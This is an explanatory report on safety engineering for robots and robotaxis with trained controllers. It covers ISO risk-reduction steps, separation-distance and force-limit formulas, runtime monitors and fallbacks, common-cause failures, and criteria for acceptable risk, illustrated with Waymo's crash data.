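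Some developers could train the model to list the people it detects as an extra output, then set limits on that list and use it to diagnose failures. However, the model might list a child correctly and still drive on, because nothing guarantees that the steering depends on the list. Testers would have to check the list and the steering together.

The team can also put requirements on the commands the model issues. Feng and colleagues recommend checking a robot's proposed actions against physical constraints, because filtering its instructions doesn't establish whether a movement is safe. A limit on acceleration works even when the model misinterprets its inputs. But a rule such as "move slowly within a metre of a person" requires detecting people, so the team needs a separate detector or sensor, which has its own miss rate. A robot that always moves slowly doesn't need this detector or sensor,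 but it takes longer to finish its tasks.

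## Reducing risk by design, limits and independent protection

Inherently safe design means changing the machine itself to remove a hazard or reduce its harm, for example by making a robot always move slowly. ISO 12100, the machinery standard, puts this step first, followed by safeguards and then information for use.

In a public draft of the next edition, ISO (2025) points out that designers can eliminate a hazard only in the first step. Safeguards and warnings make harm less likely but leave the hazard in place. In June 2026, ISO still listed the new edition as a draft on which voting had closed.

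The table applies the steps to two machines. The examples are invented.

| Step | Robot arm that packs boxes | Robotaxi |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | A light arm with weak motors, rounded edges and no gaps that could trap a hand | A lower top speed, and routes that avoid fast junctions |
| Safeguarding | A fence whose gate stops the arm when it opens, or a laser scanner | Emergency braking with its own radar |
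| Information for use | Training for the people who load the boxes | Seat-belt reminders for passengers, and instructions for fire crews on moving a stopped car |

A robotaxi at 30 km/h has 36% of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h, whatever its software does. Limiting it to walking pace would reduce that energy further, but few people would use it. ISO tells designers to consider safety first, then the machine's ability to do its job, then ease of use and finally cost, so a team may move on to safeguards when a safer design isn't practicable.

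Designers must also consider whether people will defeat a safeguard. If a scanner stops the arm every time a colleague walks past, somebody may eventually turn the scanner to face the wall. ISO lists slower production among the reasons people bypass protections.

ISO distinguishes the residual risk after the designer's measures from the residual risk after the user adds measures such as staff training. Pedestrians around a robotaxi get no training, so nearly all their protection has to come from the design and the safeguards.

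### Keeping robots and people apart

A fence protects people from an arm but also stops them from working beside it. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot may move near a person only if it can stop before they meet. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) lists the terms of the minimum distance, which add up to:

$$S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C$$

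Here $v_h$ and $v_r$ are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, $T_r$ is the system's reaction time, $T_s$ the robot's stopping time and $S_s$ its braking distance. $C$ combines the margins for measurement errors and for a hand that gets past the sensor before it reacts. For a person walking at 1.6 m/s and a robot moving at 1.0 m/s, the sum might be:

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
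|---|---|---|
| The person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| The robot moves before its brakes act | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| The robot brakes | | 0.15 |
| Margins | | 0.20 |
| Total | | 1.09 |

More than half of the distance comes from the person's movement. If the robot moves at half the speed with the same brakes, it stops in half the time and the distance falls from 1.09 to 0.69 metres. At the original speed, a sensor that takes 0.2 seconds longer to react raises the distance to 1.61 metres. The distance also depends on the assumed walking speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* uses 0.8 m/s because its workspace is small, and using 1.6 m/s would add 18 cm to its distance. In the example above, a person running at 3 m/s would need 1.65 metres, so 1.09 metres wouldn't protect them.

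A controller can also use the formula in reverse, to find how fast the robot may move at the current distance $S$. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) takes this approach. If the robot slows down at a constant rate $a$, the limit is:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (aT_r)^2 + 2a(S - C)} - aT_r - v_h$$

With the brakes in the example, the robot may move at 1.0 m/s when the person is 1.09 metres away and at 0.5 m/s when they are 0.69 metres away. It must stand still when they are 0.36 metres away.

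*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a simpler scheme, in which a laser scanner watches two zones. The arm slows steadily as someone crosses the outer zone and stops when they enter the inner one. If the zones end at 1.09 and 2 metres, the arm runs at 45% of its normal speed when a person is 1.5 metres away.

None of these calculations uses the robot's plan. The scanner measures the distance to the nearest object and doesn't have to recognise it as a person. Whatever movement a trained planner proposes, the scanner will stop the arm at the same distance. For this to work, the scanner needs its own logic and a direct connection to the brakes, and the planner must have no way to override it. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016) likewise assigns the monitoring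 to external observer systems.

An external monitor may still rely on the robot for some of its data. In *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring*, Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues (2012) tracked people with laser scanners but took the robot's position and speed from the robot itself. If a robot reports 0.5 m/s while moving at 1.0 m/s, the monitor will let a person come within 0.69 metres when the required distance is 1.09 metres. Designers can avoid this error by fitting a separate speed sensor, or by always assuming the robot's top speed and accepting a larger distance.

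### Force limits and the 2025 robot standard

Separation monitoring rules out contact while the robot is moving. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it gentle enough not to injure anyone. In *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning*, the limit comes from the energy of the collision:

$$\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{m_r m_h}{m_r + m_h}\,v^2 \le \frac{F_{\max}^2}{2k}$$

$F_{\max}$ is the highest permitted force on the body part that the robot hits, and $k$ is that part's stiffness. The effective masses of the robot and the body part are $m_r$ and $m_h$. With invented values of 150 newtons, 25,000 newtons per metre, 10 kg and 40 kg, the collision may transfer up to 0.45 joules, and the robot may move at up to 0.34 m/s. A robot twice as heavy could move at only 0.26 m/s.

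The limits on force and energy don't prevent every injury. A robot that stays within them can still cut someone if it is holding a knife, because the blade concentrates the force on a thin edge. Feng and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work beside people, therefore also limits pressure. A factory can choose one tool for an arm and measure the pressure that tool exerts. This is harder to do for a household robot, which may pick up whatever it is asked to fetch.

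The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, now contains most of this material. ISO (2025) published the new edition of Part 2, which covers robot applications, in February 2025. The Robot Report says the revision took nearly eight years and absorbed the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) compares the old and new editions. The formulas for separation distance are now in a normative annex, which companies must follow to claim conformity, while the method for measuring force and pressure is in an informative annex, which only gives guidance. The new edition also ties separation monitoring more closely to functional safety, so the scanner and stop circuit must be reliable even if the distance is correct.

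The United States has adopted the standard as R15.06-2025. *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* (van der Hoeven, 2025) reports that the new version replaces the word "cobot" with "collaborative application". The new term fits the knife example better, because an arm that is harmless with a sponge can be dangerous with a blade.

### A simple fallback behind a learned controller

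A robotaxi can't simply keep its distance from everything, because it passes within a metre or two of parked cars all day. One common design, often called the Simplex architecture, has three parts:

- A complex controller, which may be a trained model, drives the car in normal conditions.
- A simple fallback, such as braking in a straight line, takes over when necessary. Engineers can check it thoroughly.
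- A runtime monitor decides when to switch to the fallback.

The monitor must switch to the fallback early enough for the fallback to prevent the accident. The shuttle in "Setting safety requirements for a trained model" travels at 10 m/s and needs 15 metres to react and stop. If its monitor checks the road ten times a second, the shuttle travels 1 metre between checks, so the monitor must switch when an obstacle is within 16 metres. If its sensor works only up to 12 metres, the shuttle must drive no faster than 8.4 m/s.

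With this design, the safety argument for collisions that braking can prevent depends on the monitor, the switch and the brakes, and doesn't require the trained controller to be predictable. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guarding AI this way because nobody understands its internal workings well enough to rule out failures. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they cite nuclear plants, where protection systems enforce limits on pressure, temperature and flow instead of measuring the core in detail.

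Monitoring is harder on a street because the monitor also has to recognize objects. A robot arm can stop for any object without much harm, but a car that brakes hard for every plastic bag will eventually be hit from behind. To tell a bag from a child, the monitor probably needs a trained model of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and suggest relying less on that model by using different kinds of sensors, restricting each function to a very narrow operating domain, or backing up the monitor with a simpler one. For example, a trained monitor could brake early for people, while a simple radar system brakes late for anything large and solid. The radar would not prevent every collision, but it would make some less severe.

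### What two kinds of monitor can guarantee

An out-of-distribution detector compares the current input with the data used in training and raises an alarm if they look too different. It might warn of fog if the training pictures contained none. A control barrier function checks the robot's movement instead. Engineers define a quantity $h$ that is positive or zero in every safe state, such as the distance to a person minus the minimum permitted distance. The robot may then give only commands that satisfy:

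$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

With $\alpha$ set to 1 per second and the person standing still, a robot 1 metre outside the minimum distance may approach at up to 1 m/s. When it is half a metre outside, it may approach at only 0.5 m/s. It has to slow down as it gets closer, so it never crosses the minimum distance.

| | Out-of-distribution detector | Control barrier function |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Whether an input resembles the training data | Whether a command keeps the robot in a safe state |
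| What engineers can prove | At most, a limit on false alarms for familiar inputs | The robot never leaves the set of safe states |
| What the proof assumes | Familiar inputs come from the same source as the data used to set the alarm | The sensors and the model of the robot's motion are accurate, and a permitted command always exists |
| What it can miss | A familiar-looking picture that the trained model misinterprets | A person whom the sensors don't detect |

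The barrier function gives a much stronger guarantee, but its assumptions can fail. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s when $h$ is 1 metre, the robot has to back away at 0.6 m/s, which it can't do with a wall behind it. Separation monitoring requires only that the robot has stopped by the time the person reaches it.

The choice of $h$ also affects how much work the robot gets done. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, explain that ordinary filters stop the robot unnecessarily because they assume people move at a constant velocity. Their function also uses the person's acceleration to predict how close the robot and the person would come during a worst-case stop. Of the two versions they compared, the one that adjusted the robot's speed kept it closer to its planned path, reducing the average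 path error by 63%. The prediction still depends on tracking the person correctly.

The two monitors can complement each other. A robot could slow down when an out-of-distribution detector flags fog, and a barrier function could keep it away from the people its sensors still detect. Both might fail to protect a worker in a yellow jacket on a clear day, because the image looks ordinary and the person detector misses the worker.

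### Estimating risk during operation

A monitor that can only stop the system or let it continue does not account for how well the other protections are working. *ReSonAte* (2021) presents a program that estimates a vehicle's collision rate as conditions change. The program uses a bow-tie diagram, which shows threats on the left, a loss of control in the middle and consequences on the right, with barriers between them.

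In the main example, a trained network steers a simulated car using cameras. The threats are pedestrians who cross the road and other vehicles in the car's path. The event in the middle is that the car approaches one of them too fast. The network is the barrier on the left because it should slow down in time, and emergency braking by radar is the barrier on the right. The program multiplies the rate of each threat by the chance that each barrier fails:

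$$R_{\text{collision}} = \left[\sum_i R_i\,(1 - b_i)\right](1 - b_{\text{brake}})$$

$R_i$ is how often threat $i$ occurs, and $b_i$ and $b_{\text{brake}}$ are the chances that the network and the brakes prevent harm in the current conditions. Suppose the car meets two threats a minute, the network prevents harm from 90% of them, and the brakes stop 75% of the rest from causing a collision. The expected rate is 2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.05 collisions a minute. If heavy rain disturbs the radar and the brakes stop only 50%, the rate doubles to 0.1.

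The researchers estimated these chances from simulations. To measure how well the network handles vehicles ahead, they ran 300 scenes in which a vehicle ahead was the only threat and counted the failures. They related the network's success to the outputs of an out-of-distribution detector and of monitors for blurred and blocked cameras. The detector's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 98% for unusually bright scenes. They related the brakes' success to rainfall and radar failures.

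The researchers then tested the program on 608 simulated scenes, in which the car had an average of 0.829 collisions a minute. The program's changing estimates of the collision rate fitted the results clearly better than a fixed rate of 0.829 did, with a log likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7, even though the fixed rate had the advantage of being calculated afterwards from the same collisions. The gain per scene was small, making each result about 5% more probable on average. The program overestimated the risk when its estimate was above one collision a minute.

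Each estimate takes only 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors it needs are slower. The monitors and their extra sensors increased the time for each cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds. A car at 10 m/s travels almost 2 metres in the additional time.

It is also unclear how well the method would work on a real robotaxi. A good car would hardly ever crash in randomly generated scenes, so it would provide far less data than one that crashes almost once a minute. *ReSonAte* acknowledges this problem and suggests deliberately searching for rare failures. The formula also assumes that the barriers share no causes of failure.

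### When one cause defeats two protections

The program can allow for some shared causes of failure because it calculates the risk separately for different conditions. Suppose two protections each fail in 1% of encounters in dry weather and 20% in heavy rain, and that one encounter in ten takes place in heavy rain. Each protection then fails in 2.9% of encounters on average. Multiplying the two averages gives a joint failure rate of 0.08%, but calculating the joint rate separately for dry weather and heavy rain gives 0.41% overall, nearly five times as high. This correction works only for causes that the team knows about and can measure.

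Even a small share of unknown causes can dominate the residual risk. Suppose a learned planner gives a dangerous command once every 1,000 hours, and an independent stop fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, a dangerous command gets through at a rate of:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = 10^{-6} \text{ per hour}$$

Now suppose that in 1% of cases, whatever misleads the planner also blinds the stop. The stop then always fails in those cases and fails at its usual rate in the other 99%:

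$$10^{-3} \times (0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.001) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-5} \text{ per hour}$$

The rate rises from one per million hours to about one per 91,000 hours. Making the stop ten times more reliable would lower it only to about one per 100,000 hours, while reducing the shared cases from 1% to 0.1% would lower it to about one per 500,000 hours. The section "How much residual risk is acceptable" discusses whether that is low enough.

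ISO recommends using different designs or technologies to avoid common-cause failures. A camera and a laser scanner are unlikely to fail together in low sun, but both could fail if they share a power supply, a dusty room or a bracket that a forklift has bent. Engineers have to trace such connections through the design and the building, because testing would take too long. To show with 95% confidence that the stop fails for fewer than 1% of dangerous commands, they would need to see it work about 300 times in a row. At one dangerous command per 1,000 hours, this takes about 300,000 hours, unless testers already know how to make the planner issue dangerous commands.

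A protection can also fail long before anyone needs it. If a scanner breaks once in 10,000 hours on average and technicians test it every 1,000 hours, it stays broken for about 500 hours before they notice. It is therefore unavailable 5% of the time, far more than the one demand in 1,000 assumed above. Testing it every 20 hours would cut this to 0.1%. For this reason, ISO asks designers who duplicate a component to detect its failure automatically or, in some cases, through regular inspection.

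### When stopping is dangerous

Most of these protections work by stopping the machine. In Automation World's *Collaborative Robot Safety*, Clara Vu of Veo Robotics, a company that applies separation monitoring, gives the reasoning: "a stationary robot is assumed to be safe." This is usually a good assumption for an arm bolted to the floor. ISO recommends stopping machines by removing voltage or pressure, so that a broken wire stops the arm instead of setting it moving. A stopped arm may still be holding something heavy, and ISO requires designers to ensure that loads stay in place or come down safely when the power fails.

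A robotaxi that has stopped in traffic is unlikely to run anyone over, but it can block an ambulance. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of interference, and Koopman and Widen place 11 of them in or near the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district where emergency crews are unusually busy. A stopped car is therefore more likely to delay help there than in a quiet suburb.

Many cars may also stop at once. Koopman and Widen describe a mass stranding attributed to an overloaded mobile phone network during a concert, although the concert was not on the street where the cars stopped. ISO's draft requires machines under wireless control to stop automatically when they lose the signal. That is sensible for a single crane, but a network failure can affect a whole fleet.

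Suppose each of 300 robotaxis stops unexpectedly once every 1,000 hours and stays stopped for ten minutes. If the stops are independent, an average of 0.05 cars are stranded at any moment, which would barely affect a city's traffic. But if all the cars need the same network, one network failure can strand all 300. Koopman and Widen ask what would happen after an earthquake, when the network might fail just as ambulances needed the roads.

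Moving can be worse than stopping, as the Cruise dragging case showed. A design could use different safe states for different situations. After hitting someone, the car would stay still until a person had checked underneath it. If it lost its network connection in an empty street, it could drive slowly to the kerb using its own sensors. Fire crews would need a quick way to move it if both the connection and the sensors failed. Each option needs its own hazard analysis, because the car may misjudge which situation it is in.

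Walking robots have a more immediate problem, because they need power to stay upright. Suppose a 60 kg humanoid loses power and its centre of mass drops by 80 cm. It hits the floor, or a person, with about 470 joules, roughly 1,000 times the limit in the earlier collision example. If it is 1.7 metres tall, it could land on someone standing more than 1.5 metres away.

The robot could crouch or sit down before switching off, but its balance controller would have to keep working until it finished. If that controller is a trained model, the emergency stop depends on the kind of component it is supposed to protect people from. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) examines this problem for a humanoid behind a light curtain, a row of beams that triggers a stop when someone breaks them. The distance between the curtain and the hazard is:

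$$S = KT + C$$

$K$ is the person's assumed walking speed of 1.6 m/s, $T$ is the time the whole system takes to stop, and $C$ allows for a body part that reaches partly through the beams. For a curtain that detects objects of 30 mm or more, $C$ is 0.128 metres. A machine that stops in 0.4 seconds needs 0.77 metres of separation, while one that takes 2 seconds to sit down needs 3.33 metres. If the robot can also walk towards the curtain, the distance has to include the robot's own movement.

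A humanoid's stopping time depends on its balance controller and on how far through a step the robot is. The study could therefore only use the longest time measured, and it describes the resulting distance as bounded rather than certified. It claims that engineers could assess the sensors and the safety controller with established methods, but it does not claim certification for the complete robot.

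ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Meanwhile, a company can keep people outside the area where the robot might fall, or use a lighter, shorter robot. On a flat floor, the company can also put the robot's arms on a wide, wheeled base that stays upright without power.

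## How much residual risk is acceptable

After engineers have reduced a machine's risk, somebody has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Earlier examples took a limit, such as one collision in 10 million hours, as given. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2022 EU regulation under which makers of automated driving systems define their own acceptance criteria, and notes that ISO 26262 states none. The lack of stated criteria mattered less for driver assistance. The driver could overrule the system, so human ability served as the reference for accepted risk, but a driverless car has no such reference.

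### Four criteria

The vehicle standards' criterion is the absence of unreasonable risk, which NHTSA also uses when it acts against defects. To apply it, a team estimates the risk and compares it with what the society concerned would accept. This works for a lift, which people have used for generations, but works badly for a new machine because people may not have a settled view yet. Residents might tolerate a robotaxi that occasionally blocks a street, but be outraged when it blocks an ambulance.

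British safety law uses a different criterion, that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A company has to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, so the company must estimate both. Suppose an extra sensor costs a shuttle operator £50,000 a year and prevents one serious injury every ten years. If preventing the injury is worth £300,000, the benefit is £30,000 a year, and an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the sensor. But if a cost is grossly disproportionate only when it is more than three times the benefit, the operator must fit the sensor. The method is hard to apply when the sensor protects against unidentified triggering conditions, because nobody can estimate the benefit.

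Railway engineers often require a new system to be at least as safe overall as the equivalent existing one, a rule known by its French abbreviation, GAMAB. To apply it, they need injury records for the existing system and an injury forecast for the new one. The rule can't be applied when there is no equivalent system, and it sets a low standard when the existing system is dangerous.

The last criterion, positive risk balance, requires a machine to cause less harm overall than human drivers. Developers have to measure total harm per mile for both, on comparable roads. A German government ethics commission proposed the criterion in 2017 alongside other restrictions, such as a ban on choosing victims by personal characteristics. Koopman and Widen observe that the car industry usually singles out the risk balance, and that Waymo and Cruise both relied on it in their public messages. The criterion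 works poorly for a machine that shifts harm from one group to another.

The criteria can give different results for the same machine. Suppose a town wants to replace its buses, which seriously injure two people a year, with driverless shuttles that would injure three. If the passengers drove themselves, they would injure six. The shuttles have a positive risk balance compared with human car drivers but are less safe than the buses they replace. ALARP would also require the operator to fit every sensor that passes the cost test. Whether three injuries a year are unreasonable depends on what the people of the town consider acceptable.

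### Waymo's crash record

The best evidence for a positive risk balance comes from Waymo's robotaxis. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes on surface streets (roads other than freeways) with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
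|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An injury in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |

The first three pairs of counts are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes. Waymo shows its confidence intervals only as bars on a chart, so the intervals in the table are a rough calculation that treats the human rate as exact.

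The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and mileage estimates. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that drivers fail to report. The comparison includes crashes regardless of fault and injuries to people outside the car.

Waymo's researchers developed this method and published it in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) applied it to the first 56.7 million miles. The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. *Rise of the machines*, a preprint by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), used the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA. The researchers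 kept only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police.

Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The check is not fully independent, because Waymo supplied the mileage and its website quotes an IIHS officer under the heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

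The two analyses use very different human benchmarks. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes in San Francisco at 6.71 per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, which raises the human rate by almost half. Another part probably arises because Waymo gives extra weight to busy districts, while the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area. Waymo's latest injury rate for all cities, 0.67, is still 55% lower than the IIHS human rate of 1.49. That comparison is unfavourable to Waymo, because its figure includes minor injuries that the police might never hear about.

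Other features of the fleet explain some of the difference in injuries. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample, 31 were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. Waymo's cars are also newer than average. According to Waymo, a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent models.

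Robotaxis with a lower injury rate per mile could still cause more harm if they add enough traffic. Waymo argues that it would have to increase total mileage by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes. That threshold is too low, because at 18% of the human injury rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced before injuries rose. Replacing a bus ride with a robotaxi trip may add risk even if the robotaxi is somewhat safer than a human-driven car, because, as Koopman and Widen point out, human-driven cars are far more dangerous than mass transit.

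#### What the figures leave out

The comparison leaves out some harm. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 driverless crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind, and the reviewers thought Waymo could not have prevented most of the 78. But they also describe a Waymo that entered a freeway by mistake and stopped in a lane. An SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet.

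Waymo's comparison counts only crashes on surface streets in which something touches the Waymo, so it would exclude the pickup truck's fall. The human benchmark excludes the same kinds of events, but a fleet whose typical mistake is to stop in the wrong place may benefit more from the exclusion. Waymo's comparison also leaves out delays to ambulances.

The figures also don't cover other companies. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, and calls for better data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage. It can therefore cover every company that files reports, but it can't establish whether any of them crashes less often than people do.

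#### Whether the data settle deaths

Waymo has driven enough miles to settle how it compares with human drivers on injuries and airbag deployments on the streets where it operates. Waymo says the mileage is not enough for deaths, which it doesn't report separately. IIHS data imply that about 2.2 human-driven vehicles are in fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about six over Waymo's distance. Waymo had three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal, not counting any for which it could not get a police report. At the human rate, there would be three or fewer fatal crashes about 15% of the time, so this limit doesn't show an improvement. If only one was fatal, the chance of so few would be below 2%. The comparison on deaths may therefore be close to settled, at least for surface streets without snow.

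A single crash could also change the count of three substantially. *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reports a crash that November in which one person suffered life-threatening injuries. Waymo counts vehicles rather than crashes, so this crash could add two to the total. Police were still investigating the cause.

Average human drivers may be the wrong comparison. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that the average includes too much dangerous driving to be a good standard. Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a fleet "safe", since the human rate includes drunk and distracted drivers. If attentive, sober drivers had half the average injury rate, Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82% to 64%. Nobody can calculate the real figure because nobody records how many miles such drivers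 cover. The UN regulation on automated driving uses a competent driver as its standard (see "The safety case before and after release").

Waymo judges whether its cars are safe enough before release, through a safety case whose goal is the absence of unreasonable risk. It uses its crash record as a later check and doesn't present it as proof that the cars are safe enough.

### The case against net risk alone

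Koopman and Widen argue that less harm overall is not a sufficient standard. In their example, total road deaths fall by half while pedestrian deaths double. With invented numbers, a region's annual deaths might change like this:

| | Human drivers | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 20 | 40 |
| Everyone else | 80 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

The cars save 50 lives a year, but they have made a person who walks everywhere twice as likely to die, and the benefit has gone to other people.

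Waymo's record doesn't show this pattern, since injuries in pedestrian crashes fell by more than injuries overall. But a breakdown by crash type can't reveal every such shift, because it doesn't separate out wheelchair users, fire crews or the residents of one district.

Koopman and Widen also describe a hypothetical car that rolls through stop signs, like those in the recall described earlier, and a study that finds this reduces rear-end collisions. No risk shifts from one group to another, but they expect that many people would still call the risk unreasonable because the developer has automated a breach of the law. If the car then hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect, its good average safety record would not excuse the collision. Courts likewise do not accept a human driver's twenty years without a crash as a defence for running a stop sign.

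They therefore propose defining a system as acceptably safe when a safety case shows that it meets a set of safety constraints. These constraints are limits that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or other aspects of the system. Their definition of risk covers patterns of losses as well as single losses, and losses can include wider harms to society, such as blocking a fire engine.

The difference from net risk is easy to write down. Let $m_g$ be the harm that the machine causes to group $g$, and $h_g$ the harm that human drivers cause to the same group. A positive risk balance requires only that

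$$\sum_g m_g < \sum_g h_g$$

while a constraint on distribution could add that $m_g \le h_g$ for every group. The cars in the table meet the first condition and fail the second. Koopman and Widen would allow a positive risk balance as one constraint among several, next to limits on single hazards, on total risk and on particular patterns of harm. Some constraints are rules of behaviour. For example, a robotaxi might have to pull out of the travel lanes whenever a fire engine with its siren on is near, whatever its software estimates about the risk of a collision.

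Such rules spare the developer from analysing every effect on a city's emergency services. But the definition doesn't specify who counts as a stakeholder, or what happens when constraints conflict, as when a car that should stay still after a collision is blocking a fire engine. Developers would still have to decide which constraint takes priority, so part of the argument about how much risk is reasonable would become an argument about the list of constraints. Koopman and Widen offer their definitions as the start of a discussion.

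### Whether constraints would cost lives

Koopman and Widen concede that some constraints might reduce net safety. Waymo argues against waiting and cites a RAND study that modelled early and late releases of automated cars. In the model, releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

In the invented region, suppose the developers need two years to fix the problem with pedestrians. If driverless cars could replace every human driver at once, waiting for the fix would save 40 pedestrians but lead to 140 other deaths, a net loss of 100 lives. This is a serious objection to waiting. It holds even though the pedestrians never agreed to the risk, because many of the 140 never agreed to the risk from human drivers either.

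If the fleet would have done only 1% of the driving in those two years, waiting leads to the loss of only about one life. However, if waiting also delays the fleet's later growth by two years, the eventual loss is again about 100 lives. The objection therefore depends on whether developers can meet the constraint while the fleet grows. Often they can, for instance by having the vehicles drive slowly on streets with many pedestrians until the detector improves.

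Breaking a constraint can cause delay too. Teoh and colleagues note that two crashes, the one in Tempe and the one in which a Cruise car dragged a person, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes involved. A rule that made Cruise's car wait after hitting a person would have reduced its driving time very little.

The objection also depends on the developer knowing how many lives the machine will save. Before release, the developer can only forecast that number, because it can't measure a death rate with a test fleet. A forecast of 50 lives a year is weak grounds for overriding a constraint if the actual number could just as well be zero.

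The objection does succeed, though, against an absolute rule that no group may ever be worse off. Such a rule would block cars that caused one additional pedestrian death a year, even if they saved 70 other people. A regulator could instead limit how much worse off any group may be and set a deadline for the developer to close the gap. People who propose a constraint should also estimate the harm it would cause, just as the developer should estimate the harm from the risk.

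### Who bears the risk

A robotaxi passenger chooses the trip, benefits from it and sits in a modern car with seat belts and airbags. She can't judge the software, so her consent means little unless the company publishes its crash record, which would let her compare the robotaxi with a taxi or a bus.

A passer-by has not chosen to take on the vehicle's risk and may get nothing in return. The only benefit that everyone on the pavement shares is a lower risk of being hit. A separate risk limit for each group therefore makes most sense for people outside the vehicle, because nothing else compensates them if their risk rises. Koopman and Widen accept that ordinary risk calculations may be adequate where money is a morally acceptable remedy, which is easier to argue for minor vehicle damage than for a death.

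A factory worker falls in between. The employer pays and trains her and has a legal duty to protect her, and she may have a say through a union or a safety committee. But she spends whole shifts near the same robot and could lose her job if she refuses to work there. Guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive reflects this difference by suggesting that a risk of death above about one in 1,000 a year is intolerable for a worker, and above one in 10,000 for a member of the public on whom others impose the risk. Employers still have to reduce risks that fall under these limits as far as reasonably practicable.

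The average risk can be within these limits while some people's risk exceeds them. If a fleet causes one death a year in a city of a million people, the average annual risk is one in a million. If half of that risk falls on 500 people who repair roads and respond to crashes, each of them faces a risk of one in 1,000. The same concern applies to neighborhoods such as San Francisco's Tenderloin, where robotaxis repeatedly got in the way of fire crews. Koopman and Widen question testing immature technology in such vulnerable communities, whose residents may bear more of the risk than the cars' passengers.

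### A benchmark for a household robot

For a robot that serves tea to an elderly person, there is no benchmark like the crash rate of human drivers. Hospitals record scalds, and American authorities collect data on injuries linked to consumer products, but nobody records how many hours people spend carrying hot drinks. Without those hours, we can't calculate a human injury rate to compare with the robot's.

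It is also unclear whose accident rate the robot's should be compared with. If Grandma now makes her own tea with unsteady hands, the robot has to be safer than she is, which may be easy. If a trained carer makes it, the standard is higher. The child on the floor complicates both comparisons, because a robot that protects Grandma from scalds could still run into the child. An appliance such as a kettle is also a poor comparison, because it doesn't move towards people.

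Researchers could measure how often people are injured doing chores and use that rate as a benchmark for household robots. If 2,000 households each kept a diary of one hour of chores a day for a year, they would record 730,000 hours. A thousand robots working two hours a day would match that total in a year. If people needed medical treatment once per 100,000 hours of chores, the diaries would contain about seven cases, and a robot fleet that caused none in the same number of hours would very probably be safer than the people. The diaries would have to cover homes and tasks similar to the robots', and families might forget small injuries, much as drivers fail to report minor crashes.

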